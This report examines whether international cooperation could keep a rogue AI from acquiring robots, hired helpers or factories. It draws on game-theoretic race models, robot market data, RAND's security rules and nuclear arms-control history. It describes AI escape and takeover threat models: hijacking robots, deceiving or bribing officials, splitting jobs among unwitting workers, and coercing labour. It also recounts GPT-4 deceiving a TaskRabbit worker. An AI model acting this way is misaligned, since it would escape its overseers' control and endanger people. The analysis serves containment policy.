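# Could global cooperation keep an AI from acquiring a physical body?

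## What embodiment means, and why denying it would need many governments

Embodiment is an AI system's ability to act on the physical world through machines it controls, such as robots, vehicles, drones or factory equipment. A system that steers a forklift has some embodiment, while a plain chatbot has none, because it only produces text and a person decides what to do with it. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) describe embodied systems as ones that can exist in, learn from, reason about and act in the physical world, and they think government rules for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles leave many of the resulting risks uncovered. This report can use a looser definition, in which the system doesn't have to run on the machine or learn from it. A program on a server in one country that drives a forklift in another is embodied for as long as the connection holds.

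A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. A military drone that kills on its owner's orders is therefore not rogue, and neither is a program that misbehaves until its operator switches it off. How seriously to take the possibility of a rogue AI depends on what one expects of the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into a "mirage" camp, which thinks AI is oversold, a "normal technology" camp, which compares it to steam or electricity, and an "autonomous power" camp, which thinks current systems may be early versions of ones that escape human control. In the last camp's scenarios, a failure of oversight could make the AI itself the threat. The Federation leaves open which view is right.

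Containment means keeping an AI system from spreading, gaining resources or acting beyond set limits. Denying it embodiment is one part of containment but isn't enough, since an AI without a robot could still break into computers or steal money. Embodiment matters because computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply. An AI with no machines or hired helpers to do this work depends on people who could stop doing it.

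### The argument and where it could break

The claim at issue is that containing a determined AI would need international cooperation without precedent. As an argument it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system can reach the physical world by several routes. It might take over machines that are online, buy or rent robots, or pay people to act for it.
2. Each route runs through many countries and many firms.
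3. One lax actor on one route may be enough to let the AI through.
4. So keeping a determined AI from a body needs the cooperation of nearly every government and firm concerned.

The step from "may be enough" to "needs nearly everyone" depends on an unstated judgement about the stakes. People tolerate imperfect border controls and tax systems because each failure does little harm. They would want near-perfect enforcement only if a single failure could be ruinous and irreversible.

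The number of routes depends on the machines and hired workers available now. Each route may not pass through many countries, because supply sometimes narrows to a chokepoint, a stage with so few producers that controlling them controls the product. Controls on AI chips are an attempt to use one. If robots had a similar chokepoint, a few governments could do what would otherwise take about two hundred. The most direct test of the idea that one lax actor is enough comes from things that copy themselves, such as the smallpox virus and a computer worm called Conficker. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with the talks on autonomous weapons, show how much restraint states have accepted and what they gave up. The evidence on whether governments would act in time is newer, and includes draft agreements on advanced AI, a simulated attack by rogue agents, and the break-ins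 by AI agents in 2026.

Smallpox eradication is a precedent for cooperation among all countries, since it required every country to eliminate the disease, and it succeeded. But there may be no precedent for cooperation that broad that must also be fast and work against an opponent that deliberately changes its methods.

### Three tasks that go by one name

People who talk about stopping a rogue AI from getting a body often have quite different jobs in mind.

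One task is to limit what bodies exist before any AI seeks one. Governments could cap the number of certain robots, require a physical off switch, or keep some factories off the internet. Manufacturers, armies and customers who want the machines would oppose these limits, but slow negotiation is tolerable because no AI is evading capture at this stage. The main drawback is that the limits would burden everyone who would use a robot innocently, possibly for decades, to guard against something that has not happened yet.

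Catching an escaped AI of modest ability is more like fighting a disease outbreak. The program copies itself, hides, and perhaps rents servers under false names, but the people chasing it can understand what it is doing and learn from their mistakes. Delays of hours or days matter, so a treaty that takes four years to negotiate helps only if it already exists. Success depends mostly on who can call whom, and whether the person who answers has the authority to shut down a computer.

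An AI might also outthink its pursuers. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, helps distinguish this case by limiting its analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks much weaker systems would pose little risk to humanity. Strategic models stop applying to dramatically stronger ones, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows.

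If Goldstein is right about that upper range, the historical cases offer little guidance there, because no virus or smuggler ever understood its pursuers better than they understood themselves. If an AI could deceive or bribe officials at will, getting every last government to join an agreement would hardly matter. Governments would have to cooperate earlier, by limiting the bodies available or by not building the AI. Arguments about containment go wrong when they confuse stopping a weaker AI with stopping a superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost every field). Some cite the defeat of a computer worm as reassurance about superintelligence, and others dismiss a measure that would stop a clumsy AI because it wouldn't stop a brilliant one. A weaker AI might also become much more capable during an emergency if it gained enough hardware, since Goldstein expects capabilities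 to grow in jumps as data and computing power increase.

### Weakest links

Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A state can tax its people to provide such goods, but no one can tax countries to provide the ones that depend on many governments, so those tend to be in short supply. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by how individual efforts combine to provide them.

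Some goods depend on the best single effort. A private American foundation funded the research that led to the polio vaccines, which the whole world uses. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short commentary on climate negotiations, gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. One country with the right technology would find it worthwhile to deflect the asteroid alone, and everyone else would survive without contributing. Other goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Cutting greenhouse gases is an example, because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Still others depend on whoever does least, which is known as the weakest-link problem. Eradicating a disease is the clearest case, since "failure by just one country to eliminate the disease foils the entire effort", as Barrett puts it.

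He also counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, which is probably the closest parallel to a rogue AI in his chapter. A pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own precautions, and it cannot rely on the others to take theirs. So governments are likely to underspend on prevention and instead fund ways to limit damage at home, such as stockpiling vaccine. Similarly, a government that doubts its neighbours' control over their robots might harden its own power grid before it polices its own robot exporters. That would be sensible for the country, but an AI could still get a robot through those exporters.

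A country can be a weak link because it is unable to cooperate or because it is unwilling. Resources points to Somalia, where the last case of naturally spreading smallpox occurred in 1977. Somalia had a government that could help then, but it had none after 1991, and Resources doubts that eradication could succeed under such conditions. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book on the subject, concludes that every nation has a reason to support the stability of all the others. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on COVID-19, applies the same reasoning to rich countries, warning that if one country relaxes its controls and causes an outbreak, all the rest suffer, however careful they have been.

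Unwillingness is harder to fix with aid. Barrett shows that eradicating a disease can be easier than it sounds, because a country's incentive to eliminate it may grow as others do so. Once every other country is free of the disease, the last one can end it for good and stop paying for vaccination, and if that reward is big enough, no one needs to force it. With robots, the incentive to cooperate may well shrink as others join, because if every other country restricted a useful machine, the last holdout would have the market to itself.

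The chance that every actor holds firm falls quickly as the number of actors grows. Suppose each actor holds firm with probability 0.99 and failures are independent. The probability that ten actors all hold firm is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. For a hundred actors it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one fails nearly two times in three. To bring the probability for a hundred actors back to 0.90, each would have to hold firm with a probability of about 0.999.

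Real failures are not independent, though, and it isn't obvious whether assuming independence overstates or understates the danger. One flaw in widely used robot software could open machines in every country on the same day. If each actor still has a 1% risk of failure, this correlation makes it more likely that every actor holds. In the extreme case where all hold or fail together, a hundred actors hold with probability 0.99. But when they do fail together, no unaffected neighbour is left to help. An intelligent opponent makes matters worse because it doesn't pick a country at random. It probes many countries and returns to those with weak defences, so the chance of stopping it depends almost entirely on the weakest actor rather than on the average reliability of 0.99.

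However, one failure need not be fatal if others can repair it. If other governments notice and close nine breaches in ten before an AI can use them, the effective failure rate per actor drops from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that all hundred actors succeed then returns to 0.90, even though none of them has become more careful. A few capable states could do much of this repair, which makes part of the problem more like the asteroid than smallpox. How large a part depends on whether a breach stays small long enough for someone to find it. Thousands of copies of a model on private computers would be much harder to recover than a stolen forklift.

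### Would governments restrain themselves?

A government can be the weak link for its own reasons, but governments also watch each other, and the usual worry is that no great power will hold back while its rival pushes ahead. Game theorists describe this with a small table in which two governments each choose to restrain themselves or to race. Racing means developing more capable AI and more autonomous machines before the safeguards are ready. Each number in the table is how good an outcome is for one government, and the other faces the same table.

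| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the table describes a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 against 4) or races too (2 against 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

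If the 5 is changed to a 3, the game becomes an assurance game. Each side still does better by racing if the other races, but it now does better by showing restraint if it can trust the other to do the same. If p is the probability that the other side shows restraint, restraint yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least two-thirds.

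A shared danger can turn the first game into the second, even if neither government becomes more generous. Suppose both governments come to believe that a race by either of them might release an AI that harms both, and that this belief takes d points off every outcome except mutual restraint. Racing alone is then worth 5 − d. If d is greater than 1, each government does better by showing restraint when the other does, and the trust each side needs is 2/(1 + d). That is two-thirds again at d = 2, and one-third at d = 5.

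In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this argument to superintelligence. They start from the premises of people who want the United States to race, chiefly that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that losing control of such a powerful technology would be catastrophic, and that rivals would have a reason to attack before it was finished, so informed governments would prefer mutual restraint. Their payoffs strongly favor mutual cooperation, at 10 each, over mutual racing, at 1 each. Their printed table swaps the other two payoffs relative to the game described in the text. With that corrected, cooperating becomes a government's better choice once the chance that the other side is cooperating exceeds about 11%.

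That figure depends on the assumed payoffs, and an example in the same paper points the other way. In it, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If being at China's mercy counts as no better than losing control, a government that cares about its own survival will build it. Restraint may also be harder than it was with nuclear weapons, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The main question is therefore whether leaders are more afraid of losing control of superintelligence than of a rival building it first.

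*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad losing control of AI would have to be for two states to pause rather than race. Racing gives a state an advantage in speed, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from losing control at C, so a state that races and wins gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas imply that both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face an assurance game, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above about 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the model's uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and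 2.2, because racing is less worthwhile if superintelligence may not be possible. If one state is well ahead, its lead may be large enough for it to pause while the other uses the pause to catch up.

The paper is a preprint without peer review, and its 15% is a rough reading of surveys of AI researchers. It argues that governments' estimate of C has been rising, citing opinion polls, open letters, the Bletchley Declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes founded since. These are fair evidence of concern but weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices, because signing a declaration or founding an institute requires a government to give up very little. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions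 for cooperation, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one set of equations, though it still depends on what leaders believe.

The assurance game is harder than the table suggests for two reasons. First, both governments must see the danger. If one puts the payoff in the corner of the table at 3 and the other still puts it at 5, the unworried government races regardless, and the worried one, knowing this, races too. Second, Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range in which a pause is rational, and the weakest-link arithmetic shows why. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if everyone else restrains, and a government still needs to be two-thirds confident that they all will. With one rival, it needs only that much confidence in the rival, but with a hundred others acting independently, it would need to be 99.6% sure of each.

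Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also be enough to start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the story of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this story could provoke Beijing into racing. If that is right, American estimates of p are too low. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting (*Artificial General Intelligence*), recommended cooperating early on concrete, lower-stakes issues to set a precedent. This is sound advice in an assurance game, because a record of kept promises is one of the few things that can raise p.

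All of these models are about building superintelligence. The stakes of restraining robots would be smaller on both sides, because no single robot gives a country decisive military power and the danger from any one robot is less vivid. But the everyday profits from robots are larger and more widely spread.

### Checking on each other

Verification lets the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In an assurance game, it gives each side reason to trust the other more (a higher p) without changing the payoffs. It need not be perfect. Katzke and Futerman point out that the trust required falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so an agreement can tolerate more doubt when the shared danger is greater. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, verification helps only if there is also some penalty for cheating. The checks must also be quick enough. An inspection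 every spring might reveal a factory that makes forbidden robots, but it would come too late to deal with an AI that had escaped the previous autumn.

Inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that help an enemy, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), consider this the main obstacle to arms control, ahead of any lack of interest in saving money on weapons. The trade-off is worst for dual-use technology when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed for this reason, but that a superintelligence project would stand out because of its enormous data centres. Robots seem more like AI in general, because a machine that moves pallets in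 a warehouse can also move ammunition in a depot, and an inspector checking its use would have to see the depot.

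## The bodies available now: robots, connected machines and hired people

The large number of robots makes inspecting them harder. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. An AI might break into machines like these, or their owners might put it in charge of them. It could also pay or persuade people to act for it, or try to build its own factories. Different people would have to block each route, at very different costs.

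### How many robots there are, and who makes them

Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, where they weld, lift or pack. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, of which 354,000, or 59%, were in China. The United States installed almost 38,500, Japan about 36,200, South Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000. Those five countries account for about four-fifths of the year's new robots. They also had 76% of the robots in use in 2024, based on the national shares in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

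A factory arm can't leave its building. Robots that move around are a smaller business, except in the home. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 that carried goods around warehouses and similar places, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which draws on another IFR release. Households bought close to 20 million robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025), but most of them clean floors or mow lawns.

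Humanoid robots come closest to a general-purpose body, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. IFR counted about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 shipped worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's estimate of nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times the figure a year earlier. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since IFR, for instance, leaves out consumer and military humanoids.

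Few of these machines do ordinary work yet. *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives a breakdown by Counterpoint Research, which made the estimate of 22,000. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, so factories and warehouses worldwide received roughly 4,000 humanoids. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, an IFR official says carmakers are running pilots with single- or double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

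Humanoids do have something like a chokepoint, because two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports that the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped 86%. Beijing could therefore restrict most of the world's supply by regulating a few firms, but it has a strong reason not to. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system.

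Other kinds of robot have no such bottleneck. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 944 known makers of service robots, 80% of which have no more than 500 employees. According to I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*, Chinese makers supply 55% of the industrial robots installed in China, while the United States buys most of its industrial robots from Japan and Europe. An agreement to limit these robots would need at least China, Japan and several European countries, all of which earn money from selling them.

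### Taking over machines that are already deployed

Commercial robots have had serious security flaws. The security company Recorded Future warns that intruders could use hacked humanoid robots for industrial espionage or physical attacks (Fierce Network, *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat*).

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest treatment of the danger. It warns that a single software update might give an enemy equipped with AI control of millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones. The attacker could be a criminal, an organised group, a hostile state or a rogue AI. Robots are useful to any of these because they already have access to people's homes, warehouses and streets. If many robots shared one software flaw, an attacker could send them all the same malicious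 instructions, and a capable AI could carry out those instructions intelligently in each place. In the paper's main example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of American container traffic, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services would use.

The scenario assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will arrive. They are most worried about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. The onboard computing matters because a robot that carries the model can keep operating after someone cuts its connection to a distant server, which would end the AGI's control of a robot that depends on that server.

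Very few of the robots counted above have all three features. A hijacked factory arm could ruin products or injure a worker, but it couldn't go anywhere, and the paper says a hacked Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. So "millions" is a fair count of the machines an attacker might disrupt, but far too high for the bodies an AI could use to live without people. The gap will narrow if humanoids sell as forecast. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million by then.

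### RAND's framework and its sample rules

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies in a three-layer pyramid. The base is safe design. A robot should cope with traffic and bad weather, fail gracefully, and move to a safe place when it breaks down, and people should monitor the critical points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, including manufacturer liability, safety standards, zones that robots may not enter, and bans on the most dangerous operations or combinations of features.

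The paper also offers nine sample rules. Most of them divide fairly naturally into work a government can do at home and work only the maker can do, though the paper doesn't sort them by who would have to act.

| Sample rule | What one country could do alone | What it needs from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the software that controls a robot, only AI specialised for the task | Ban the sale and use of other controllers | Proof of what the controller contains |
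| No AGI writing or downloading controllers without human approval | Bind its own AI firms and robot operators | Controllers that reject unapproved code |
| No wireless reception except from authorised sources | Test robots for open channels | Hardware with no hidden ones |
| Limits on speed, range of motion and force | Measure them, and set limits for workplaces | Limits that software can't override |
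| Software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | License the stations | Robots that refuse updates by any other path |
| Encrypted wireless access for authorised human controllers | Decide who is authorised | A secure channel |
| Receivers for signals that tell robots to keep away | Put transmitters at refineries and airports | Receivers, and robots that obey them |
| Built-in safe shutdown | Choose where robots should stop or land | Shutdown modes that still work in a hijacked robot |
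| A beacon giving location and status | Monitor the signals | A beacon that reports truthfully |

A country with a large market can secure much of what the right-hand column lists by refusing to admit robots that don't comply. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that foreign companies might have to meet American standards before selling in the United States. Checking compliance is harder. An inspector can measure a robot's speed in an afternoon, but would probably need the maker's code, and some knowledge of how it builds and distributes updates, to establish that the software has no backdoor. Foreign firms would hesitate to hand that over, especially to a rival government.

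The rules also have gaps. Updating by wire would slow an attacker who wanted to change a million robots overnight, and it would keep strangers out of the update process. But an attacker who had already broken into the maker's systems could corrupt an update before it was delivered through the authorised cable. The encrypted channel for human controllers has a similar weakness, because anyone who stole the keys could control the robots.

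National rules would do more to protect the United States, which is the aim of RAND's paper, than to contain a rogue AI. If Washington enforced all nine rules, robots on American soil would be harder to turn against Americans, whatever other countries did. But a rogue AI could still use robots in any country without the rules.

Even within one country, restrictions on robots would have drawbacks, because the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. The paper therefore finds few if any "no regrets" options, meaning restrictions that a government would be glad to have imposed even if the danger never materialised. It identifies two obstacles to a ban. First, people have to agree that a ban is necessary, and in most cases they may expect the robots' benefits to outweigh the risk. Second, someone has to enforce it against malicious builders who ignore the law and legitimate ones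 who follow its wording but evade its intent. There would also be more robots than inspectors could easily examine.

The paper therefore recommends matching restrictions to the setting. A specialised floor-cleaning robot should be legal in most homes and offices, but not in a military command centre. Designers should leave out any sensor, arm or processor that the job doesn't require, and regulators should ask makers to justify any they add. The paper still recommends banning armed, generally capable robots running AGI from all civilian use. It also recommends that governments soon set up institutions to oversee robots, similar to aviation regulators, while designs are still easy to change.

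China makes most of the world's humanoids, and RAND's paper suggests that the United States compete by building up its own robot industry, securing its supply chains and preventing the export of sensitive technology. These steps would reduce the danger of Chinese firms putting compromised robots into American buildings, but they would not make robots in China harder for an AI to take over, and they might make Beijing less willing to discuss common standards.

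### Machines that owners hand over

Owners have good commercial reasons to let AI run their machines, so an AI may not need to break into them. LiveNews.co.nz reports that renting robots as a service is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States. An AI with money and a plausible company name might be able to rent one too.

General AI models were still poor robot operators in late 2025. In the Butter-Bench test, Andon Labs connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, against an average of 95% for people. The models were more useful as engineers. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, two teams of employees with no robotics expertise tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished seven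 of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these results are better evidence of where the difficulty lay than of the limits of 2026 models. Robot hardware also still limits physical skill. IFR says that most humanoids in use are still specialised and often need a remote human operator.

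Closing this route would require nearly every owner to keep AI from controlling their machines, or at least to ensure that a person can overrule it. No one could tell in advance when handing control to an AI was a mistake, because a robot that follows a well-behaved AI looks the same as one whose AI will later turn rogue. Armies would have to accept limits too, including on weapons that select their own targets.

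The cost would be enormous if the rule covered all AI. Industrial robot installations alone are worth a record $16.7 billion, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), and buyers expect to earn more from the machines than they spend. RAND's version would cost less, because it would allow specialised AI in the controller and would even let an AGI help design the controller. But owners would lose robots that can do whatever someone asks. That flexibility is most of the reason for buying a humanoid, so the rule would most affect the fastest-growing part of the market.

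### People who work for an AI

Humans are far more dexterous than any robot, and they already live almost everywhere. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described a test in which the model persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers helped with some of the steps, so the test showed that the model could deceive a worker but provided much less evidence about whether it could run an operation alone.

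By 2026 an AI no longer had to pretend to be a person to hire someone. RentAHuman, a website that opened that February, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) find and hire people for errands. Most agents on such a service would presumably be working for someone who knew about it, but a worker who collects a parcel can't easily tell whether anyone is supervising the agent.

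To close this route, job sites and payment companies would have to identify a responsible human behind every client. One country could require this of firms under its jurisdiction, but an AI could use a site elsewhere, or find workers by email and pay them in cryptocurrency. It could also recruit a person to pose as the client. These checks would therefore stop careless attempts more reliably than determined ones. They would also mean more paperwork and less privacy for everyone who hires help online, and some small jobs would no longer be worth posting.

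Unlike robots, hired people can become suspicious, talk to each other and quit. An AI could hide its purpose by splitting a job into innocent pieces, so that one person rents a room, another receives equipment and a third plugs it in. This works for small projects, but a large one needs people who understand how the pieces fit together, and any of them might go to the police.

### Factories of its own

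An AI that could build its own robots and replace its own chips would not need hijacked machines or willing helpers, but this is the hardest route. A robot factory needs land, electricity, machine tools, motors and a steady supply of parts, and nearly all of these come from other businesses that employ people. Worldwide, manufacturers had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024. South Korea, the most automated country, had 1,220.

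Fewer actors would have to cooperate here, because a factory is large, takes a long time to build and stays in one place. The host government could find it and shut it down if it wanted to and someone had noticed who was really in charge. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials if the benefits can't justify the risk. That ban would cost little today, but a broader ban on factories that run without people would cost more each year as owners found ways to do without staff, and any country that refused to join would attract the investment.

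### Would an AI still need people?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that an AI would still depend on people to maintain its power supply and hardware. If so, an AI that killed or drove away the people who do this work would soon destroy itself.

How soon an AI would need physical maintenance depends on which part of its infrastructure fails first. If 5% of its servers broke each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after about 13 years, and the AI might use that time to improve its position. Electricity would probably fail much earlier, since power stations need fuel, repairs and people to respond to faults. Cooling systems break down too. The AI would therefore most urgently need labour to keep the grid and its building running. Much of that work involves climbing, crawling and handling unfamiliar parts, which robots do badly.

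The opposing argument is that an AI doesn't need robots if it can pay or deceive people. A technician who replaces a faulty server doesn't know what every program on it is doing, and a power company supplies anyone who pays the bill. The people an AI depends on have leverage over it only if they know about it and can withhold their labour together. An AI that passed for an ordinary customer could get what it needs from the economy for years, much as a criminal organisation does, without owning a robot.

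Both arguments seem right, but for AIs in different situations. Hired people may well be enough for an AI that stays hidden. They would be much less reliable for an AI in open conflict with humanity, because wages are useful only while people can spend them, and most people would stop working for an employer that was trying to kill them. The AI might threaten some of them into staying, but coercing the workforce of an electricity grid would take guards, who would have to be robots or more people. Robots therefore matter most to an AI that wants to stop depending on human society. Keeping robots scarce wouldn't prevent an AI from surviving in secret, but it would give the AI a strong reason not to destroy the people who keep it running.

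Automation weakens that protection, but only slowly at the pace of recent years. World robot density rose from 163 to 177 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in the latest year IFR reports, an increase of about 9%. If it continued to rise at that rate, the world would reach South Korea's current level in about 23 years, and South Korean factories still employ many people. IFR expects annual installations to grow steadily, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

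These figures could make the risk look smaller than it is, because they count machines without measuring what the machines can do. A humanoid that can only dance at a trade fair might become a competent electrician after a software update, if its hands and sensors were good enough. In that case the erosion would depend on how many robots with capable hardware owners had already bought for other reasons, and the humanoid forecasts for 2030 would matter more than the history of factory arms. IFR is cautious about the hardware, citing weak manipulation, high maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case.

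People can also lose the ability to do without robots. Vermeer and colleagues point out that trained humans might be in short supply after a robot attack if robots had already taken over repairing infrastructure. Such a society couldn't easily switch off its robots, even if it discovered that an AI was controlling them, because its electricity and water would depend on them.

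## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Limiting a technology is least disruptive before people depend on it, and in 1946 hardly anyone depended on nuclear energy. There were no nuclear power stations, and only the United States had the bomb. That year, in the Baruch Plan, it offered to hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body, but the plan was never adopted. In 1968 governments agreed to a more modest treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most countries promise not to build the bomb and let inspectors check.

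### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the vote

American officials worried about an arms race before they had a working bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a memo from September 1944 in which two senior science administrators warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out an American position. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March.

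The consultants assumed that inspection alone would fail. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every activity with a military use. Countries could keep power stations and research laboratories, which the Authority would license and inspect. International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine would have broken the rules and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owner intended. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country could seize all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants wrongly believed that the Authority could treat reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

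President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the policy, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy", and he changed the policy. His version, presented on 14 June 1946, left mining and refining to private companies. It promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack. It would also have abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that no great power could block action against itself, and it called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

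Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Historians believe Moscow made this offer for propaganda and didn't expect Washington to accept it.

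The two sides then argued at length about the veto, which probably mattered little. Baruch's critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without Soviet cooperation, so it failed. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

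### Who goes first

Under the American proposals, countries would share information and accept inspection first, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Even the Acheson-Lilienthal report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed at the start.

Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories to a country that could still bomb them. The United States could also have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection. He thought the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have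 destroyed its main counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe before anyone knew whether the checks worked.

Dividing the exchange into small steps could ease this problem by limiting what each side risks at once, but it works best when both sides can reverse their steps. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs, because its engineers would still have known how, but the Soviet Union couldn't have made the location of its uranium secret again. An agreement on AI could have the same problem if one government had to disclose its data centres or robot factories before the other stopped work.

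### Lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even if both governments had handled it better. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and didn't seem to fear an arms race. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival, an acute case of the transparency-security trade-off. American support was also weak, because many officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year.

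This history is a reason to be cautious about models of an AI race in which a country with a long lead can safely pause. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and officials who believed its lead would last saw less reason to bargain.

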